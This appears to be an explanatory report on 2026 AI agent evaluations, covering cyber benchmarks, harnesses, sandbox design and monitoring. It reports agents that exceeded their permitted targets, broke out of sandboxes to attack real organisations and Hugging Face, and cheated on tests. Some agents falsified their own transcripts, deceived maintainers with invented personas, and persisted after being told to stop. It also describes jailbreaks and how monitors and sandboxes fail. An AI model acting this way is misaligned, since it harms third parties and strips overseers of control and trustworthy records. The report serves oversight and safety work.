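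Graders saw the task, each tool call with the agent's stated reasoning, the tool's reply and the final message, so they could catch an agent that carried out a harmful request and then claimed to have refused it. An agent's steps also matter in tests of ability. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* points out that two models with the same success rate can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

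People and two AI models graded the runs. One model disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such judges can't yet reliably replace human graders. Newer models may do better, but these judges followed one agent at a time, and a team of agents is harder to follow.

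Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs to make multi-agent runs readable. They tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 investigated a machine-learning problem and wrote a research paper. A human operator helped with practical matters such as permissions. The agent started sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. The sub-agents' work accounted for 89% of those tokens, so someone who read only the lead agent's messages would have missed most of what happened. The agents also passed work to one another through shared files. Transect found 922 cases in which one part of the system opened a file that another had written, and in 346 of these both parts were sub-agents.

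Transect places the run on a timeline of the lead agent's 580 outputs. It marks recorded events, such as the start of a sub-agent or a message from the operator, and shows how the tokens were used. An AI model labels each output by the kind of work it contains, and reviewers can trace every label back to the transcript. Reviewing and writing the paper used about three-quarters of the new tokens, and only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising".

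Reviewers still have to decide what this means. The agent may have had few ideas, or the labels may have missed them, since each output gets only one label for its main activity. The harness may also have been poorly suited to research. Opus 4.7 both did the work and labelled it, and it gave about 82% of the outputs the same label in all five passes. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but Pilditch and colleagues had no human experts' labels to check their accuracy against.

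Transect gives a less clear view of the sub-agents because it labels them by what the lead agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did. This is a serious limitation in a safety test, where the tester most wants to find any sub-agent that departed from its instructions. The purpose of 558 of the 922 file exchanges remained unclear, and opening a file doesn't prove that an agent used its contents. The tool can direct reviewers to the most important passages, but people with the right expertise still have to read them.

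### Harnesses that come after release

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents pressured over several turns, treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment. On that view, each harness customers build after release needs a new test. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared bare models with science agents built on them and found that some attacks that mostly failed against the bare model worked much better against the agent. The researchers don't yet know which parts of the harness are responsible.

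In February 2026, this problem became a public dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model uses extra computation to answer. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google announced an upgrade that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Google released the upgrade without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. It had published one for the previous generation, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and had promised in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* to give safety testers access to the new mode before subscribers got it.

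Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "seems nuts" if Google had made no model card for such a large jump in ability. Google first gave an answer that it later corrected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports Google's corrected position, which was that its safety framework didn't require tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would share the results.

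Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that anyone willing to build a harness that uses even more computation than Deep Think could already well exceed its abilities. Companies should therefore, he said, estimate what the underlying model could do with, say, $1,000 of computation and a very good harness. If they did, releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little, except that casual users could get a good harness more easily. In a later talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that testers plot performance against compute instead of reporting a single score, and that companies update their safety frameworks to match.

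Mowshowitz replied that Google needed to test either way. If outsiders could build an equally good harness, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in one when it launched the model. If they couldn't, the new harness needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty is working out how to turn $1,000 of computation into a better answer, so a company that sells a ready-made way to do this also helps people who couldn't have built it. Brown's proposal is a good way to measure what a skilled attacker could do, but it is less helpful for judging how many people will have that ability after a release.

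The dispute also rested on many people's mistaken assumption that a better harness explained the jump. The upgraded Deep Think ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and an early version of Deep Think had scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think and 84.6% with it, so the mode added only 7.5 points. This doesn't refute Brown's general argument, but a harness built around the old model was a poor guide to this release.

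Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the company ran most of its tests for severe risks with Deep Think mode on, and tested cyber abilities both with and without it. The model had passed the alert level for cyber risk but remained below the threshold. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the company took cost into account, and showed no greater cyber ability even at high levels of computation. The card doesn't specify those levels, so readers can't tell whether an attacker could afford more computation.

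### Is it enough to test the strongest setting?

In capability tests, a company could skip most of the 180 settings if it knew which one was the most capable. If that setting can't carry out a dangerous attack, the weaker ones presumably can't either. But Google DeepMind's cyber results show that the more expensive mode isn't always the most capable. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the best arrangement was a team under a lead agent for financial analysis, a team of equals for web research, and a single agent for planning and software repair. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they had held back to check it. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but a company that relied on the model to rule out a dangerous ability would test the wrong arrangement about one time in eight.

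Ranking agents by ability doesn't show which will behave most safely. An agent that is better at finding software flaws isn't necessarily more likely to delete a customer's files, and a badly designed harness may cause more accidents than a good one. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 did worse in the map-reduce harness than on its own, while Llama 4 did worse on its own. A company that tested both models in only one of these settings would have missed the worse result for one of them.

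The shortcut doesn't work for safeguards either. A filter may stop a powerful agent that asks for help with a whole attack, but let through a weaker team of agents that splits the same request into six harmless-looking parts.

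## Why is an agent's ability in cyber tasks hard to measure?

A cyber test is easy to grade, because the agent either gets into the system or fails. Working out what the result means for a real company's network is much harder. Some tests resemble a real attack far more closely than others, and in 2026 agents solved even the realistic ones sooner than the testers expected.

### From hidden strings to unknown flaws

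Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest kind of test. AISI sorts its tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them, from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst who knows little about security) to expert. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code. Each task is self-contained, so testers can run many and compare models closely. But each one tests a skill in isolation, while someone breaking into a company has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

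An agent can also get the hidden string in a way the rules prohibit. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Asking the agent afterwards isn't a reliable check. According to The Decoder, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. So a solved task is good evidence of the intended skill only after someone has checked how the agent solved it.

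Cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine the skills. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around a company network to a full takeover, and testers can count how many an agent completes. But an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its failure was not evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

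In these ranges, AISI planted the weaknesses for the agent to find. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that in ExploitBench, testers give the agent the flaw. ExploitBench therefore doesn't test the search for the flaw, which may be the harder part.

The most realistic test is to look for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra found and exploited several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including flaws in mobile devices and a widely used database system. Such finds are strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but they are a poor way to measure how dangerous it is. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so testers can't calculate what share the agent found. If it finds none, the agent may be weak or the software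 may be secure. Once the makers have fixed a flaw, testers can't give the next model the same test. Irregular responsibly withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be in use, so outsiders can't judge how hard the flaws were to find.

### How quickly models outgrew the tests

In 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025 they solved about half, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

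AISI also tracks the 80% time horizon of the best models on these tasks, with the token budget held at 2.5 million. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which would make it nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

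The 4.7-month doubling time is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on a separate set of software tasks. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all too long by the same proportion, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grew with task length would distort both, and AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks.

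The longest tasks are now too easy for the best models. Even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. To find an agent's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks it sometimes fails. If an agent always solves the longest task, which is 12 hours, testers can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

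The ranges did not remain useful tests for much longer. The table shows how often models have completed three of them from start to finish. The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December.

| Range | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
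| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because each model had only ten attempts. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate in that set-up is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

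### Why harder tests cost more to build

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The network has separate zones for office work, administration and research, and automated protection on its machines. The agent starts without a login and has to take control of the research zone. The network has no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

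Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the median price, all twelve runs would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' time. The range is still useful for testing weaker models, but AISI already needs a harder test for the strongest.

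Tests that use unknown flaws in real software have another cost. To grade them reliably, a tester needs real flaws that no one has published, and these are for sale. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would use such flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, he says that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments, which push up the price. Buying a set of 20, the size of OpenAI's new V8 test, would cost $1 million to $2 million at those prices.

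The flaws also lose their value as test material. If someone else finds and publishes a flaw, or the software's makers fix it, the solution can end up in the next model's training data. A tester who keeps a flaw secret to protect the test leaves the software's users exposed.

One AI company dismissed Canal's problem, telling him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the tester would have no known answers to grade against. The agent might also attack systems whose owners had not agreed to the test.

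An easier compromise is to test models on flaws that have only recently become public, like those in OpenAI's V8 set. The tester knows the answers but has to replace the set for each new generation of models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Cisco built a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

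### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks that nobody defends, and the agent starts with access to them. It can try one attack after another without anyone noticing. AISI pointed out in April that agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, and that it therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

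Defenders make a large difference in a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, which then shut the attacker out. An agent that could complete every step would reach the end only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would succeed about 72% of the time. Results from an undefended range can't show which figure is closer to the truth. An agent that expected defenders might also work more quietly, or give up.

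Sceptics cite the gap between tests and real attacks to argue that the danger is exaggerated. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview reports their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast, but it is weak evidence that the models lack the ability, since OpenAI's safeguards may have worked or attackers may have been slow to use the model. By December 2026, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which doesn't identify the models involved.

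Zero Energy is only a partly defended network. It has automated protection, but no security team to investigate alerts and remove an intruder. Other conditions also made the agents' task easier than it would be in a well-run company. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A wrongly configured router also let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

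Other conditions held the agents back. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools as a human attacker would. AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' general ability, especially since they did original security research that AISI hadn't seen in earlier tests. It is less convincing as a description of their ability to attack the network AISI meant to build, because the router error let the agents skip part of the attack. AISI plans to fix the error and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

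The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The result is therefore a fairly direct warning for companies where nobody watches the alerts, though it remains unclear whether a model could evade a good security team.

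### Safeguards off, then on

If an agent fails a test with the safeguards on, it may lack the ability, or a filter may have blocked it. AISI therefore measures ability with some of the filters off, under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". According to OpenAI, the model's cyber classifiers, which are separate AI filters that look for forbidden requests and actions, were off in at least one such test.

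Testing a model with the safeguards off matters even if the company never sells that version, because somebody may find a way around the safeguards or steal the model. The test also gives some idea of what many people will be able to do later, because similar abilities soon appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

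Testing with the safeguards off doesn't show what a customer can do today, so testers also turn them on and try to get past them. They may measure how many jailbreak attempts the model refuses, or how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request. AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in a later generation, about 40 times as long. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

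Even if Astra can always break into a network and refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, those two results don't give an attacker's overall chance of success. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%. But a long attack may need many forbidden requests to succeed, and OpenAI may detect the first few and close the account. To measure the overall chance, testers have to attempt whole attacks against the model with all of its safeguards working.

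Even then, results under one set of safeguards may not apply to every version of a model or every customer. In response to the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the released model has stricter protection against high-risk cyber requests, and that customers who want wider access must pass extra checks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company therefore needs to test separately what ordinary and approved customers can do with the model.

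### When an agent attacks the wrong target

Tests without safeguards can also reveal what an agent does without being asked. In September 2026 AISI published a simulation in which agents had a security task with a limited set of permitted targets, to see whether they would attack anything else. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people use.

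Pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The runs took place in a simulation with no internet connection, and the model's cyber classifiers were off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the agent also received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, which may have encouraged it to look for another way in.

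AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were permitted targets. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a system outside that list. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

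The 29.2% figure combines willingness with skill, because an agent has to both attempt the attack and finish it. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it was unwilling to attack or because it lacked the skill. Skill probably doesn't fully explain Astra's higher rate, since AISI found that Astra also engaged more often in unsanctioned attack activity in general. But the figures for completed attacks can't show how much of the difference comes from willingness.

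The figure also doesn't show how often Astra would do this in its work for customers, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks and few customers would give an agent a task like this one. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result. It might have attacked more freely if it believed that nobody could be harmed, or less freely if it suspected a test. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation.

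OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion, that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In OpenAI's own test with tempting targets, Astra behaved better than Sol, the reverse of AISI's result. Both results may be correct, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of tempting target and still pursue another. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain how its test relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

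AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to what it should test for. But testers also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI says how to do this is "an urgent and open technical question".

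## What does it take to run dangerous tests safely?

Some of the incidents testers now learn from happened during tests. To find out what an agent could do for an attacker, testers give it hacking tools and a hard target, often connect it to the internet, and switch off the filters that would normally stop it. These conditions make the results realistic, but they also mean the agent may attack people who never agreed to take part if something goes wrong with the set-up.

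Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, all got past the intended limits of a test in 2026. The causes and remedies differ. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed sandbox, the testing firm Irregular left a sandbox connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI deliberately connected its sandbox to the internet.

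### Breaking out of a closed test

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, which didn't keep their activity separate, and some began using it to leave each other messages. Agents eventually got out of the test through a previously unknown flaw, according to SC Media, and broke into Hugging Face.

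Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part. But that percentage can't be used as a rate of misbehaviour, because the agents influenced one another. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

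The trouble started with impossible tasks, which required agents to exploit a flaw that nobody could exploit. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the flaw. But they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how the scorer worked was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face. As far as they know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

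Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI says the agents ran code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service. OpenAI has also accepted that warning signs in the weeks before the breach could have led it to respond sooner.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened and used about $400,000 of free computing credit. That is more than nine times the earlier estimate for running AISI's cyber suite on three model versions in four settings. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too long to read in full, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. A sandbox failure can therefore damage the evidence testers need to understand it.

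### Connected by mistake

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs that summer and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. All three involved a third-party test environment that Anthropic believed had no internet access. It did have access, because of what the company called a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*.

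Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of these cases, in which a model had to help a malicious employee get confidential data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers normally check company names for such scenarios, but they missed that this one matched a real web domain. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise, attacked it and got into a live database. OpenAI adds that its models had been told there was no internet access.

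In one of Anthropic's other two cases, 15 outside systems downloaded harmful code that a model had written, and a security firm's scanner ran it. In the other, an internal version of Claude failed to break into its assigned target, then searched the internet for another and broke into it.

Irregular argues that the mix-up over the name reveals little about any particular model, since the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is fair, because the name and the instructions both misled the models. But the version of Claude that went looking for a target nobody had given it was still at fault, and would have been even in a simulation.

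A single faulty scenario affected several companies because they used the same tester, Irregular. Irregular has traced its customers' later disclosures to the same underlying problem. One of those customers was Meta, whose model changed another company's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide.

Such failures are rare in any single run. Anthropic's three cases amount to one in 47,000 runs, and Irregular puts its rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, with failures usually occurring hundreds of turns into a run. But a tester that runs thousands of simulations for every new model will eventually see rare failures. If one run in 20,000 goes out of bounds and each model gets 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident is about 22% for one model and 92% across ten.

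The victims may not notice either. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the activity until the company told them, according to SC Media.

### Connected on purpose

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

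In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on a person being alert.

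Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, which misbehaved in nine of them, or about one in five. Sol misbehaved in one of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, which makes the large gap between the models less reliable. One agent left public messages and working accounts for others on the same task, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

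As at OpenAI, a faulty task was part of the cause. An error in the instructions for some runs made it seem to the agent that the range couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Broken tasks had already made test results less credible in the international joint exercise, and these two incidents suggest they can also make a test more dangerous. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the information they needed.

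According to OpenAI, the instructions also didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for, though they did list some systems as out of bounds. Business Standard reports that Anthropic made the same point in its reply and added that the conditions didn't represent any of its production models. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough.

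Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but Anthropic's review gives a reason not to rely on them. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even when the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. A model that suspects a test may not believe such a message, and AISI still has mixed evidence about what the agent thought was real. What the agent believed makes little difference for containment, because an agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a fictional one can do the same damage as one that knows the maintainer is real.

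These hazards also arise outside cyber tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. They happened during an alignment evaluation (a test of how a model behaves) involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents didn't access any private data. The July incidents had been public for more than two months by then, so publicity alone hadn't prevented another one.

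Anthropic also found problems when it extended its review beyond cybersecurity. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online science tool, found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a made-up tip to a police website. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the July ones. Still, precautions limited to tests labelled "cyber" would not have covered any of these cases.

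### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones. It announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed with new safeguards, Reuters reported. The safeguards include hardened sandboxes, monitoring during runs and stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring is reliable. It also dropped some public benchmarks and moved others offline. Its new blocking tools stopped every case it had reported, but this is weak evidence that they would stop kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

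AISI ended all the affected runs within an hour of discovering the problem and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announces that it can resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes:

- Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in the cyber ranges. When they do allow it, network controls limit what the agent can reach.
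- Monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Several AISI teams spent about two months making the changes, with help from the NCSC. Some of the most demanding government tests were on hold during that time, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra, the most dangerous cyber model it had declared to date, at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

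In the July test, the misbehaviour began on the 25th, but AISI did not notice it until the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. A live monitor built for the evaluation might have stopped the agent on the first day.

Such a monitor is hard to build for cyber tests because an agent doing what the testers asked also looks like an attacker. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity. Suppose a monitor catches every run that goes out of bounds and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. If one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, reviewers will get about 100 false alarms for each real one. Checking where an agent's traffic is going is usually easier than judging what the agent is trying to do, and a traffic check was enough to reveal AISI's incident. Monitoring also takes computing power that a lab could use for other work.

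OpenAI promised in August to review its arrangements with outside testers. The review covers how to identify the riskier evaluations, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, what monitoring to require, and when a tester must stop. Agreeing on these points in writing should help prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and its partner. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and recheck fictional names before every run, because people register new domains all the time.

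A commentary in SC Media proposes that every run leave a dated record of the harness version, the network access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. The record would be easy to keep, and a tester that later discovers a fault could use it to look up which customers' runs were affected instead of reconstructing them from old logs. It wouldn't stop an agent from escaping the test environment. But the faults at Irregular affected several customers, and a company that relies on an outside tester needs some way to learn about problems found in another customer's test.

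### What a closed test can't measure

Dangerous tests can be run offline for safety, but Irregular argues that this makes them less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, and that they may then miss the risk they were designed to find. For example, an offline agent can't look up the manual for an unfamiliar program.

The two Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access. Being offline can't have exaggerated their success, so the test gave a clear warning without putting anyone outside it at risk. But AISI can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures whether it would have succeeded with tools from the internet. Success in a closed test is therefore more informative than failure, which is a problem for a company that wants to use a failed attack as evidence that its model is safe to release.

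It makes sense to test an agent offline first, and to connect it to the internet only if it fails the task offline and an online result could change a decision. An agent that has already shown a dangerous ability offline doesn't need to show it again online. This order would keep the most capable agents off the internet most often, though it wouldn't help with tests meant solely to see how an agent uses live websites.

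A compromise is to let the agent reach only what it needs, such as a store of approved software. AISI's new network controls aim for something like this. The Hugging Face breach shows the weakness of this approach. OpenAI's agents were offline except for the service they used to install software, and they used that service to communicate with each other. Testers therefore have to secure each permitted connection as carefully as the rest of the sandbox.

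Closed tests can also increase evaluation awareness, since a simulated internet with a few made-up companies may look artificial. Sandboxes can also leak information. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite the countermeasures AISI had taken. An agent with that much information could easily conclude that it was in a test.

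Safety instructions can affect what a test measures. If testers tell an agent not to contact anyone outside the range, they learn whether it obeys, but not whether it would have stayed inside without being told. AISI's simulated supply-chain test handled this well by running Astra both with and without an explicit list of permitted targets. This was safe because the simulation had no internet connection. Repeating the July test on the live internet would be irresponsible.

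### Would a better sandbox be enough?

Researchers cited by Morris think that people largely know how to secure a test environment, but that cost and competition discourage companies from doing it properly. They recommend networks with no outside connection and strict separation between test machines and a company's everyday systems. Most of the 2026 cases support their view. Irregular's models got out through a connection that should have been closed, and AISI's got out through one that was open deliberately but that nobody had limited. Security engineers already know how to prevent both kinds of failure.

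Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of evaluations, which leaves little time to check a complicated environment. A secure environment also slows down the company that pays for it, while outsiders bear much of the damage from an insecure one. Guidance is becoming easier to find, including *Securing AI testing environments* from the Australian government's cyber security agency, but it doesn't give hurried testers more time. Andrew Yoon, of the research group CivAI, is among those who see a case for outside oversight of how labs run their tests, especially with the safeguards off.

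A more pessimistic view is that no sandbox is sure to hold a much more capable system. Engineers secure a sandbox against the attacks they can think of, but the agents that most need containing are the ones that find new ones. The escape at OpenAI is the best evidence for this view because it used a previously unknown flaw. The evidence isn't conclusive, since stricter separation between the agents and OpenAI's shared services might have blocked that route even if nobody knew about the flaw.

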